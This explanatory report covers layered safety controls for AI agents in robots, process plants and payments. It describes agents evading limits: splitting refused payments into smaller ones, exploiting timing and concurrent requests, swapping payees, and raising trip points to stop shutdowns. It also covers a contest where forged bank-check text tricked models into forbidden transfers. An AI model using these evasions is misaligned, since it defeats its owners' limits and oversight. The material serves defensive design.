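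Nobody can write a separate rule for every household accident, so Google DeepMind researchers tried to generate rules from data. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) started with ordinary photographs of homes and offices. One AI model suggested a hazard to add, such as a small child beside the robot, and another edited the picture. A model then wrote good and bad instructions for the scene, with rules to prevent the bad ones. The team combined these rules into "constitutions", lists of plain-language principles that a robot's model reads before judging an instruction.

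They also had a model look for cases in which a rule would give the wrong answer, and then amend the rule. For example, Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human would forbid life-saving surgery, so the amended version requires the robot to minimize harm. For one generated constitution, amendments raised agreement with human judgments from 68.7% to 80.6%.

The best constitution matched people's judgments in 84.3% of cases, which was better than using no constitution or one written by people. An error in about one case in six is still far too many for a final check on a robot, though newer models may do better. Some of the errors may also reflect disagreement about what is desirable, which can depend on the setting. Grabbing a chainsaw may be sensible for a demolition robot but alarming for a robot butler. Sermanet and colleagues proposed putting the constitution in a protected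 "safety brain" between the planner and the robot's controls, but they did not build it. If the planner itself is given the constitution, it may misapply it like any other instruction.

All these plan filters can approve an action that later becomes dangerous. Qin and colleagues therefore added a monitor that keeps checking while the robot acts and can pause it, undo the last step or call a person. In simulation, they compared their system with simplified versions of RoboGuard and an earlier constitution-based filter. Before execution, all three stopped the same 96.2% of unauthorized requests. During execution, only the system with the monitor caught any violations, and it caught 61.3% of them.

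The comparison mainly confirms that a filter without a monitor cannot detect what happens after the robot starts. Qin and colleagues set the monitor's detection probability themselves, at an average of 60%, so the 61.3% result does not measure how well real sensors would perform. The monitor caught only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close, because it checked for people only in settings marked as shared with humans. It would therefore miss an unexpected visitor in any other setting, where the check is needed most.

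### Why a language model plans above a fast filter

A language model may need seconds to interpret a scene, and the robot keeps moving while it does. Increasing the delay in the stopping condition from 0.1 s to 5 s lowers the speed limit at 0.5 m from 1.23 m/s to about 0.10 m/s. A robot that waited for a language model to approve every movement would have to move so slowly near people that it would be almost useless there.

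Robots can divide the work by speed. A language model chooses the task and its steps, and a plan filter checks them. A faster model then turns each step into movements, which a barrier filter corrects before they reach the motors. In Agarwal's system, the movement model takes 177 ms to produce ten commands, while the barrier filter nearly always checks a command within 2.2 ms. The motor controller in Huang and colleagues' experiment runs faster, at 1,000 cycles a second. Qin and colleagues also leave the fastest loops to barrier functions or hardware interlocks, because their own checks could add too much delay.

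A robot needs both a fast filter and checks on its plans. If a user asks it to carry a knife to a child, a barrier filter may keep the blade clear of furniture but still let the robot deliver it. A plan filter can block that request, but it can't react if a child runs into the robot's path a second after the filter approves a harmless task.

The layers also need to communicate. The movement model in Agarwal's system does not receive information about a correction until it finishes its current batch of ten commands, so it may keep steering towards the obstacle for up to half a second. If the filter has to keep correcting the same movement, it should report to the planner that the route is blocked, so that the planner can choose another.

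Filters that share sensors can fail together. RoboGuard's map and Agarwal's hazard estimate both depend on the robot's own cameras, so in a combined system one dirty lens could hide a person from both the plan filter and the barrier filter. The robot therefore still needs a certified stop with separate sensors and logic.

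## Safety systems that do not depend on the AI or the policy engine

An emergency stop on a robot should work even when every program that plans or filters its movements has failed. Pressing the button typically opens a safety circuit that cuts power to the motors, either at once or after a brief controlled stop. But someone has to notice the danger and reach the button in time, so machines and plants also have automatic protection.

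### Interlocks and trips

The UK's workplace safety regulator, HSE, distinguishes between interlocks and trips. An interlock prevents a control action that could start a hazard, whether the command comes from an operator or a program, and releases once the condition that triggered it clears. A trip acts when the process has reached its trip point. HSE advises that trips should not normally reset themselves. An agent shouldn't be able to reset them either, because it could restart the equipment before anyone knew why it had stopped.

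A fired heater, which burns gas to heat a liquid flowing through tubes, needs several kinds of protection. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst, and in some refinery units the tubes contain toxic, flammable gas at high pressure. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis, describes a common arrangement in a podcast on IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants. When the flow drops, the control system first turns the flame down to a minimum, which avoids a long restart. An alarm may also prompt the operator to act. If the flow stays low, the safety instrumented system shuts off the gas.

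That system has its own flow sensor, logic unit and gas valve. If it shared the control system's sensor and that sensor stuck at a normal reading, it would miss the low flow too. A separate logic unit still works when the control computer freezes, and a separate valve can cut off the gas when the control valve has jammed open. HSE notes that valves and other actuators are often the least reliable part of a trip, and warns against assuming that a control valve can also shut off a flow completely.

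HSE recommends fail-safe equipment, such as a valve that springs shut when it loses power or its signal. If the valve supplies a heater, a cut cable then stops the heater. But removing power does not make every process safe. An overheating reactor may need emergency cooling or an injection of a chemical that stops the reaction, so its safety system also includes the pumps, water and electricity supply.

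### Failure on demand and safety integrity levels

A safety system may wait years before anyone needs it, and a fault can stay hidden all that time. Engineers therefore rate it by its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not act when the process needs it. IEC 61511 groups these probabilities into safety integrity levels (SILs):

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces accidents |
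|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The probability depends heavily on how often technicians test the system. If hidden faults arise at a rate of λ per year and a test every T years finds them all, the average probability of failure on demand is about

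λ × T ÷ 2

If a safety system develops a hidden fault once every 50 years on average and is tested yearly, the average probability that it fails when needed is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01. Testing every three years would triple that to 0.03. HSE's rule of thumb is to set the test interval to about a tenth of the average time between faults or the average time between demands, whichever is shorter.

### A layer-of-protection calculation

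Engineers combine these figures in a layer-of-protection analysis. They start with how often something goes wrong and multiply by the probability that each layer of protection fails. Suppose an agent sends one harmful command a year, the policy engine misses one in ten of them, and the safety system fails once in a hundred demands:

1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year

That is one accident in a thousand years, if the layers fail independently. A company with a hundred such units would still expect one every ten years.

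The analysis also works in reverse. Process Improvement Institute's *A Streamlined Approach for Full Compliance with SIL Assess R3* explains that it gives the probability of failure allowed for a safety function, which sets the SIL. If there is one harmful command a year and the company will accept only one accident in 10,000 years, the layers must together reduce the risk by a factor of 10,000. A policy engine that supplies a factor of 10 leaves 1,000 for the safety system, which is SIL 2. Without the engine, the company would need SIL 3. Because a SIL 2 system costs less, companies have a financial reason to overrate the engine.

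The agent's error rate is the least certain figure in this calculation. HSE does not let a plant assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. One harmful command from the agent above gets past the engine every ten years, so the agent would roughly double the demands on a safety system designed for one dangerous failure every 11 years. The plant would have to redo its analysis before switching the agent on.

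With one harmful command a week, about five a year would get past the engine, and simple multiplication would no longer give the right accident rate. If technicians tested the safety system once a year, they would find only about one in five hidden faults before a harmful command reached it. The plant could then expect an accident about every 60 years.

### When layers fail together

Suppose the policy engine and the safety system share a temperature sensor that is stuck at a normal reading 0.5% of the time. The engine still misses one harmful command in ten overall, and the safety system still fails once in a hundred demands. But whenever the sensor is stuck, both fail. The probability that a harmful command causes an accident is now

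0.005 + (0.995 × 0.0955 × 0.005) ≈ 0.0055

The first term accounts for the stuck sensor, and the second for the chance that both layers fail for other reasons. Together they give about one accident every 180 years, instead of one every thousand years. The true rate may be higher, because an agent that reads the same sensor may keep adding heat to a vessel that is already too hot.

Separate sensors can also fail together. Marszal points out that two flow sensors with separate connections to the same pipe can both clog with the same material. IEC 61511 requires engineers to assess such common causes, and using different kinds of measurement reduces them. Even a working sensor can miss a fault if it measures the wrong thing. HSE recommends monitoring the torque on a reactor's stirrer instead of its shaft speed, because the shaft keeps turning even if the blades fall off.

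A shared network can also cause the policy engine and the safety system to fail together. If the safety system receives its readings over the network that carries the agent's commands, one failed switch or one intruder could disable both. Wiring the safety sensors directly to the safety logic avoids this, and the safety system can still send copies of its readings to the control room.

The most damaging link would be an agent's ability to change trip limits. If the agent raised a trip point from 90 to 120 °C, perhaps to stop repeated shutdowns, the safety system would not act at 90 °C, however reliable its parts were. The calculation would become 1 × 0.1 × 1, or one accident in ten years. HSE similarly warned that remote diagnostic systems can affect safety functions by modifying their software or parameters. An agent on an engineer's workstation could have the same access without anyone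 intending it. A plant can require someone to turn a physical key on the safety controller before the controller accepts any change.

Layers can also share a mistaken assumption, even when they run on separate equipment. If the policy engine's ranges and the safety system's trip points come from the same hazard study, neither will protect against a danger missing from that study.

### How much protection a policy engine can claim

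IEC 61511 lets a plant count its ordinary control system as a layer of protection, but only for a risk reduction factor of 10 or less, as Kenexis explains. The limit applies because that system does not have to meet the standard's requirements for safety systems. A policy engine built as ordinary software should face the same limit. A plant should therefore assume a failure rate no lower than the 0.1 used in the calculation above, even if its engine does much better in trials.

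To be credited with even a factor of 10 in risk reduction, a layer must address the specific hazard and be independent of its cause and of the other layers. Staff must be able to audit and test the layer, protect it from tampering and control every change to it. A policy engine whose rules change every week would therefore need a weekly review. For protective functions in this range, HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* similarly calls for a precise specification, periodic tests and control over access to the software.

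The standard also limits how many parts of one accident scenario may involve the control system. Marszal's example has three: a failed control loop reduces the flow through the heater, an alarm calls the operator, and an automatic response turns down the flame. If the failed loop is the cause, the plant may count only one of the alarm and the automatic response as protection. If a pump outside the control system fails instead, the plant may count both.

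Marszal's own analysis supports this rule. Two protective functions can together reduce risk by a factor of 100 if they share only a processor and have separate sensors, input and output cards, and final devices such as valves. The shared processor prevents the control system from reaching a factor of 1,000. A standby processor does not make the two functions independent, because it takes over only if the system detects that the first one has failed.

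A plant might run its policy engine on the supervisory server that also carries the agent's setpoints and displays the alarms. If the engineers treat a bad setpoint from the agent as a control-system failure, they can count only one further layer of protection on that server, either the policy engine or the operator's response to an alarm. HSE expects the operator's response to fail about one time in ten. Running the policy engine on a separate gateway would strengthen the case for counting both layers, provided that they did not share a sensor or network.

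Older HSE guidance is stricter and treats a control-system failure as part of the cause of an accident, not as a failed protection. A plant that followed it might give the policy engine no credit as a protection. The engine would still be useful, because blocking harmful commands reduces demands on the safety system and may prevent expensive shutdowns.

### What CISA and its partners advise

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and eight partner agencies advises keeping AI out of the safety layer. It warns that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own and can produce plausible but false information, so language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for industrial equipment.

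The agencies are less strict about ordinary control. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays in the AI's response. Problems can also escalate before operators notice them. Operators can still use closed-loop agents under this advice, but they have to justify doing so.

Any process that uses AI should have a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies also recommend deciding in advance which performance and safety thresholds trigger that switch, and adding the AI's possible failures to existing safety procedures. Staff need to keep their manual skills so that they can still run the plant without the AI.

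The document is voluntary guidance and creates no legal duties, though a regulator or court might still ask why a company ignored it.

### Standards for robots and AI

A new edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, came out in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the tool, workpiece and surroundings. Part 2 now also includes requirements for robots that work beside people. A safe robot arm can be part of an unsafe application, for example if it holds a blade. An agent that invents new tasks could therefore use a robot outside the application that engineers assessed.

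Robots may need their protective functions many times a day, so engineers usually rate these functions by dangerous failures per hour. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* lists the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1, which uses performance levels from "a" to "e". Level "d", which is common for robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years. Proving that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure. For simple circuits, engineers can instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of the parts, but no comparable method exists for a large language model.

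Standards for AI in safety functions are less developed. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report that describes methods but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI used to design safety functions. A trip that protects a reactor from an agent's mistakes is in the second group, where engineers can rely on decades of experience with conventional equipment.

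The two standards bodies are turning this work into a technical specification, TS 22440. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, lists requirements for the same three uses in Part 1. According to ISO/IEC, Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on April 11, 2026.

### European law and its postponed dates

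In the European Union, two laws cover AI in machinery. The Machinery Regulation sets safety requirements for machines sold there, and the AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026. It changed how the two laws apply together and postponed the high-risk duties.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
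| January 20, 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive |
| December 2, 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for listed uses, including critical infrastructure |
| August 2, 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices; the deadline for equivalent AI rules under the Machinery Regulation |

The Machinery Regulation will require an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. The international law firm Gowling WLG, in *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), interprets this as covering any machine learning used for a safety function. The firm adds that a cyberattack must not create a hazardous situation, and that self-evolving machines must stay within defined limits however their behaviour changes. A manufacturer could meet this last duty with fixed limits that the learning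 system cannot alter.

The AI Act's high-risk duties depend partly on whether an AI system is a "safety component". The amended definition covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and components whose failure endangers them. An agent that only saves energy is therefore not a safety component unless its failure would be dangerous. A policy engine that applies fixed, human-written rules probably isn't AI under the Act. A language model that judges whether commands are safe could be a safety component, because its purpose is to prevent harm.

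The Digital Omnibus also removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that this leaves workers without AI-specific protection until August 2028. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognize a person and never applies the emergency brake, leaving no record of why.

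Moving machinery to its own regulation did not cause most of the delay, since the AI Act's duties for other products now start on the same day. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, notes that the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements will apply in the meantime. How much protection the forklift driver's colleagues eventually get depends on the Commission's text, which must require at least the testing and record-keeping that the AI Act would have imposed.

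## Caps on payments and trades

Because bank transfers have no close equivalent of a plant's safety system, companies use transaction caps to limit how much money an agent can lose before somebody notices. Banks have long set such caps for people. An agent is harder to limit because it can send hundreds of payments in the time a person takes to send one, and it may look for another route after a payment is refused.

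### Five kinds of limit

| Limit | Example | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-payment cap | At most $500 per payment | One very large payment | Many payments of $500 |
| Rolling total | At most $2,000 in any 24 hours | A long run of small payments | $2,000 every day |
| Frequency limit | At most three payments per payee in 24 hours | Repeated payments by an agent stuck in a loop | Three payments of $500 |
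| Payee allowlist | Only accounts in the supplier register | Payment to a stranger's account | A false invoice from a registered supplier |
| Second approval | A person approves payments above $400 | An unusual payment that nobody has looked at | Anything the person approves by mistake |

Suppose an agent with the first two limits receives an invoice for $2,250. The per-payment cap blocks the full amount, so the agent tries five payments of $450. The first four pass and bring the day's total to $1,800. The daily cap blocks the fifth, which would bring the total to $2,250. The payee has already received $1,800, and the agent could still send another $200 that day.

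An agent that is refused a payment may split it into smaller ones without malicious intent, because splitting is an obvious way around the refusal. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of payments between agents on blockchains, warn that a series of valid payments can break the limit the agent's owner intended through repetition, splitting or timing. Several agents can also divide the payments among themselves so that each stays within its own limits.

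A limit of three payments per payee would have ended the run at $1,350. The engine can also check for splitting directly by adding up all payments with the same invoice number and comparing the sum with the per-payment cap. The second $450 payment would then fail because it brings the invoice's total to $900.

Approval thresholds have the same weakness. If a person must approve payments above $400, an agent can send five payments of $399 without asking anyone. The threshold should apply to each payee's running total as well as to single payments. Each approval should also cover one exact account and amount, so the agent cannot change either afterwards.

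A $2,000 daily cap that resets at midnight lets an agent spend $2,000 at 23:50 and another $2,000 at 00:10. A rolling cap counts spending over the past 24 hours at each request, so it blocks the second $2,000. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol for agents that spend cryptocurrency, with rolling daily and weekly limits. Its monthly limit follows the calendar, so an agent could still spend two months' allowance around the first of the month if the daily and weekly limits allowed it.

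AESP also keeps a separate total for each currency and does not convert between them, so an agent with daily limits of $2,000 and €2,000 can spend both amounts in one day. It does not automatically approve transactions in a currency that has no stated limit, which at least prevents an agent from escaping its caps by switching to such a currency.

### Two requests at the same moment

A running total fails if two requests check it before either has changed it. Suppose the agent has already spent $1,600 of its $2,000 and sends two requests for $400 at once:

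| Step | Without reservation | With reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Request A checks the total | $1,600 + $400 = $2,000, so it passes | It passes, and the engine reserves $400 |
| Request B checks the total | $1,600 + $400 = $2,000, so it passes | $2,000 + $400 = $2,400, so it fails |
| Total after payment | $2,400 | $2,000 |

The overrun grows with the number of simultaneous requests. If ten requests for $450 arrived together at the start of the day, each would be checked against a total of zero, and the agent would spend $4,500.

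To prevent this, the engine must check the budget and reserve the money in a single step, with no other request in between. AESP does this for the daily, weekly and monthly totals together. A reservation becomes a debit when the software returns a signed payment, and AESP releases the money only if the signing fails. A signed payment that has not yet appeared on the blockchain still counts against the budget, because the agent could send it later. As a result, a signed payment that is never sent uses up part of the budget.

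*APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system in which an agent pays for each request to an online service. The system allows at most $10 per request and $100 per day. Only settled payments count toward the daily limit, so several payments in progress at once could together exceed it. Database transactions, which make other writers wait, reduce this risk on a single server. A company with several servers would need one shared record of the money reserved for pending payments.

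Retries may also cause double payments, because an agent can't tell whether a payment went through if the bank's reply gets lost. APEX labels each intended payment with a unique idempotency key. When the agent repeats a request with the same key, the system returns the first result without paying again. If the agent tries to settle the same bill with a new key, the system rejects the attempt.

The enforcement point should create the key from stable data, such as the supplier and invoice number. If the agent made up a new key for each attempt, it could pay the same invoice twice unless the system also checked for duplicate invoices.

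### The largest possible loss

Caps make it possible to calculate the worst case without estimating how often the agent makes mistakes:

largest loss = number of agents × daily cap × days until someone notices

If five agents are each capped at $2,000 in any 24-hour period and nobody notices a problem for three days, the company can lose at most 5 × $2,000 × 3 = $30,000. This assumes that every payment passes through the caps and that the engine reserves the budget correctly. If the totals reset at midnight instead, the bound is $40,000, because a 72-hour period that begins at noon touches four calendar dates.

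The company can reduce the figure in several ways:

| Arrangement | Largest loss |
|---|---|
| Five agents, $2,000 a day each, noticed after three days | $30,000 |
| The same, with a weekly cap of $4,000 per agent | $20,000 |
| No weekly cap, but noticed after one day | $10,000 |
| One daily budget of $2,000 shared by all five, noticed after three days | $6,000 |

The shared budget helps most because adding agents no longer raises the total they can spend. AESP applies a similar rule to agents that create helpers. A helper's limits come out of its parent's remaining budget, and everything the helper spends also counts against the parent, so an agent can't get around its cap by creating more agents.

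Payees can multiply a budget in the same way. Dakota, a payments vendor, explains in its documentation that each payee has a separate budget unless there is an overall ceiling. Four payees with $500 a day each allow $2,000 a day in total, and adding a fifth raises that to $2,500 with no change to any payee's limit. Dakota therefore accepts a new payee only if the rule also has an overall ceiling. It treats replacing a payee as adding one, because the new payee starts with an unused budget. Otherwise, an agent or a dishonest employee could keep swapping payees as each budget ran out.

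A freeze stops new payments but may not recover old ones. In AESP, the owner can freeze an agent at any time, but payments the software has already signed and released can still go through. The formula should therefore count days until the last such payment has settled or expired.

### The order of checks in AESP

AESP tests each request against a policy in eight steps:

1. Is the amount within the per-payment cap?
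2. Is the time within the permitted hours?
3. Is the recipient's address on the allowlist?
4. Is the blockchain on the allowlist?
5. Is the type of transaction on the allowlist?
6. If the policy requires a person to review the first payment, has the agent already made one?
7. Will enough money remain in the account?
8. Is there room in the daily, weekly and monthly budgets?

The budget check is the only one that changes the record, so it makes sense to run it last. If AESP reserved the money first and the recipient then failed the allowlist, it would have to undo the reservation.

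AESP reads the recipient and amount from the transaction it is about to sign, so an agent can't describe a $50 payment and get a signature for $5,000. If AESP can't interpret a transaction, it sends the transaction to a person.

The sixth check is narrower than its name suggests, because it tests only whether the agent has made a successful payment to any payee under the policy. Once a person has approved a payment to one supplier, the agent can pay every other supplier on the allowlist without review. A company that wants a person to review each new payee would need a stricter rule.

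The eight also include no limit on how often payments can be made. Wang points out that an attacker could queue payments for the start of the permitted hours and spend the whole remaining daily budget within seconds. The caps would still limit the loss, but nobody would have time to intervene. A limit of one payment every ten minutes would give staff a chance to stop the remaining payments.

An agent can have several policies, and AESP approves a request if any one of them permits it. Suppose a company has written these two:

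| | Routine supplies | Emergency repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Payees | Registered suppliers | Any account |
| Per-payment cap | $500 | $5,000 |
| Daily cap | $2,000 | $10,000 |

A request to pay $3,000 to an unknown account fails the first, narrow policy but passes the second, broad one. None of the eight checks determines whether there is an emergency, so only the broad policy's limits ever constrain the agent. AESP keeps one running total per agent, so the agent can spend up to $10,000 a day rather than the two daily caps' combined $12,000.

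In Cedar, the company could add a "forbid" rule that overrides every permission. In AESP, the simplest way to keep an overall daily cap of $2,000 is to write it into every policy. Wang leaves it to the owner to avoid overly broad policies, but AESP requires the owner's approval to loosen one. Raising a budget or clearing an allowlist needs a fingerprint or face scan, and adding one address needs an ordinary confirmation.

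If no policy permits a request, AESP sends it to the owner, who has 30 minutes by default to approve, reject or change it. A parent agent cannot approve its helper's request. AESP's caps therefore determine when a request needs the owner's approval, and an attacker who can persuade or tire out the owner can exceed all of them. A company can add a maximum that no ordinary approver can waive.

Wang planned a test with 1,000 harmful requests and 500 legitimate ones but has not yet reported the results. About 50 of the harmful requests would pass every check on their own and cause damage only in sequence, for example by using up the day's allowance in minutes. These cases will be the most informative, since an engine should easily catch a payment that plainly exceeds a written limit.

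### A test with human attackers

The largest published test of a payment check, *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), comes from a public contest. Uchibeke offered $6,500 in prizes to anyone who could talk an AI agent at a simulated bank into sending money where it should not. Participants wrote 4,371 attacks between March and August 2026, which Uchibeke then replayed against 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. In half of the set-up, any transfer the model requested went through, while in the other half a program first compared the transfer with a written policy.

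The main comparison uses 2,809 of the attacks, from the three contest levels in which the policy allowed some recipients and forbade others:

| | No check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs with a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs that paid a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

The check achieved this while denying only 187 of the 25,640 transfer requests from the agents that reached it. Of the denied requests, 148 named a forbidden recipient, 17 had an invalid amount, 13 exceeded a limit and 9 lacked a required code. The test is therefore much better evidence about allowlists than about caps.

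The 140 failures came from only 24 of the 790 contest sessions behind these runs, and one session produced 67. In most of the failures, the attacker pasted in text that imitated the result of the bank's own recipient check, so the model treated the account as already verified by the bank. In runs that replayed the whole conversation, these forged results led to 111 forbidden payments across seven models. The program behind the agent ignored the conversation and compared the actual account with the list.

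When a test finds no failures in n independent trials, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. Using the 790 sessions as trials gives

3 ÷ 790 = 0.38%

The per-session figure is fairer than the 0.0043% bound that comes from treating all 69,297 runs as independent, because many of those runs replay the same person's ideas on different models. Without the check, about 3% of sessions led to at least one forbidden payment.

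The zero is also less surprising than the size of the test suggests, because the check blocks the same transfers that the study counts as failures: those to recipients who are not on the list. A working check had to score zero unless an agent found a way around it. The result confirms that the check worked and that every transfer passed through it, but it does not measure how well a company would write the list.

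Every request in the test came from an attack, so the test didn't measure how often the check would block an honest payment. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, and also designed, ran and analysed the study. Others can recount the results from the published data and scoring code, which reduces the concern about this conflict of interest but does not replace an independent test with ordinary invoices.

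Five of the 14 models never paid a forbidden recipient, even without the check. Choosing one of those five may still not be enough to protect a company. The prize pool was small, and a few participants found nearly all the successful attacks, so a better-funded attacker might find others. No single attack worked on more than five models, so switching models would probably have stopped a known attack but not a new one.

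### Why an allowed payee is not proof

The strictest of the three levels allowed payments to one account. When Uchibeke replayed the attacker's final message without the check, all 14 models paid that account in 809 of the level's 1,293 attacks. The bank's instructions permitted documented transfers to it, so a payment was not necessarily a mistake. But all these messages came from people trying to extract money, and the study did not judge whether they were entitled to a payment. The check would have allowed all these payments if the amounts and codes were in order.

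An attacker in the contest gained nothing by sending money to the approved account, but in a real company, a registered supplier can send a false invoice, or an employee can add a friend's company to the register. An allowlist also protects little if it includes a marketplace where anyone can sell, since the money reaches sellers the company never reviewed.

The register should list account numbers as well as names, because fraudsters often ask a customer to send payments for a familiar supplier to a new account. Zhang and colleagues describe a related danger for agents that look for services themselves, in which attackers publish convincing descriptions of fake services or use web addresses that closely resemble real ones. If the company adds whatever the agent finds to its allowlist, the attacker's account becomes an allowed payee.

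An honest payee may still fail to deliver. In many of the blockchain systems that Zhang and colleagues surveyed, the agent continues working as soon as the payment settles, whether or not it has received the service. A company can reduce both risks by requiring the invoice to match a purchase order and a delivery record, each created by a different person or system. The policy engine then has evidence about this payment in addition to the payee's general status.

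### How payment protocols carry a user's limits

A company can use its own policy engine to enforce caps on its agents. An online shop or card network has no access to that engine, so it needs another way to check what a customer has allowed an agent to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts the limits in a mandate, a digitally signed record that is sent with the purchase.

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two modes. If the customer is present, they see the final purchase and approve it. If not, they approve limits in advance on a screen that no language model controls, and the agent later signs the final purchase with its own key. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits available for payments:

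| Limit | How the verifier tests it |
|---|---|
| Amount range | The payment is between the minimum and maximum, in the right currency |
| Total budget | Earlier payments plus this one do not exceed the maximum |
| Recurrence | Enough time has passed since the last payment, and the maximum number of payments has not been reached |
| Allowed payees | The merchant is on the customer's list |
| Execution date | The payment falls between two dates |

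In the published example, a customer authorizes an agent to buy a pair of limited-edition sneakers. The customer's mandate limits the purchase to one merchant and $200, and expires after an hour. The agent finds the sneakers for $199 and signs a second mandate for that exact purchase. The credential provider, which holds the customer's payment details, checks the payment limits and issues a payment token. The merchant checks that the item and quantity match what the customer approved, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase. All these checks must run in ordinary code, even at a company that uses a language model to communicate.

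This arrangement is good for catching an agent's mistakes because other companies apply the limits on computers the agent doesn't control. A merchant that is unsure what the customer wanted can also require the customer to come back and confirm. But the mandate can only be as precise as the limits the customer sets, so one that allows "running shoes under $200" would permit a pair that doesn't fit.

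The total budget again needs a reservation, because AP2's rule has the verifier compare the payment with the remaining budget and add the amount to the total after approval. A verifier handling two requests at once could therefore approve both, even if together they exceed the budget. The specification also forbids the agent to present the same open mandate for another purchase unless it has received a rejection for the first. But it treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the credential provider can't rely on that rule and has to keep its own record of what the agent has spent.

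AP2's examples appear to mix cents and dollars. Payment amounts are in cents, so 19900 means $199. The description of the amount range also calls for whole cents, but its example gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. The budget example uses 1000.00. A program that read a limit of 20000 cents as dollars would let the agent spend a hundred times too much. Version 0.2 is a pre-release, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*, so there is still time to correct this.

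The FIDO Alliance, the industry group known for passkeys, took over AP2's development in 2026. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group on payments. Mastercard contributed a related framework, Verifiable Intent, which records the actions a customer approved. This record can help settle a dispute after a wrong purchase, but to prevent the purchase, someone has to check it against the record first.

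Mastercard's own scheme, Agent Pay, replaces the card number with a token and confirms that the buyer has authorized the agent. The merchant and the card issuer can see that an agent is making the purchase, so the issuer can apply different rules to it. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* reports that Mastercard does not support one-time virtual card numbers as an alternative. Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, said on the third-quarter earnings call that purchases by agents were growing weekly but not yet significant overall.

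Payment companies have also begun to standardize how they identify agents. Ant International, which runs the Alipay+ network, is working on this with Mastercard and Visa, according to The Paypers' *Ant International expands AMP, partners with Visa*. Each network will keep its own process for approving payments. A shared standard would help a bank recognize an agent, but the bank would still need the customer's limits to decide whether to pay.

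These schemes mainly serve shopping. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes an initial version that supports payment methods such as credit and debit cards, with real-time bank transfers planned for later. A company whose agent pays suppliers by bank transfer therefore depends mostly on its own caps and any limits its bank offers.

### The market access rule

Fast automated spending was a problem in stock markets long before language models. In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders automatically before they reach the market.

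The rule requires controls that block any order that would take a customer's or the broker's total trading past a preset credit or capital threshold. Other controls must reject orders that appear to be duplicates and orders whose price or size looks wrong, either individually or over a short period. The broker sets the limits for all these checks. With limited exceptions, it must keep the controls under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer's trading program can't loosen them. The broker must also review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

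Trading limits closely resemble payment caps, but they must account for orders that have not yet been filled. Suppose an agent may hold at most $1 million of a stock, already owns $800,000 and places two buy orders for $150,000 each. Either order alone would keep it within the limit, but if both are filled, it will own $1.1 million. The system must therefore count the first order toward the limit when it checks the second.

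A cap on trades also limits losses less tightly than a cap on payments. An agent that pays a fraudster $2,000 loses at most $2,000, but an agent that sells borrowed shares for $2,000 has to buy them back later, and loses more than $2,000 if the price more than doubles.

### Knight Capital in 2012

The broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012, when the market access rule was already in effect. In its 2013 order against the company, the SEC traced the loss to a program that split large orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. Before that day, a technician had installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers but missed the last one.

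The eighth server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function was supposed to stop sending small orders once they had filled the large order, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that tracked how much had been filled and did not retest the function. The new software reused a setting that had once activated the old function. When orders with that setting arrived, the eighth server began sending small orders continuously.

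Knight was handling 212 customer orders on that program. Its server turned them into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. The company ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own.

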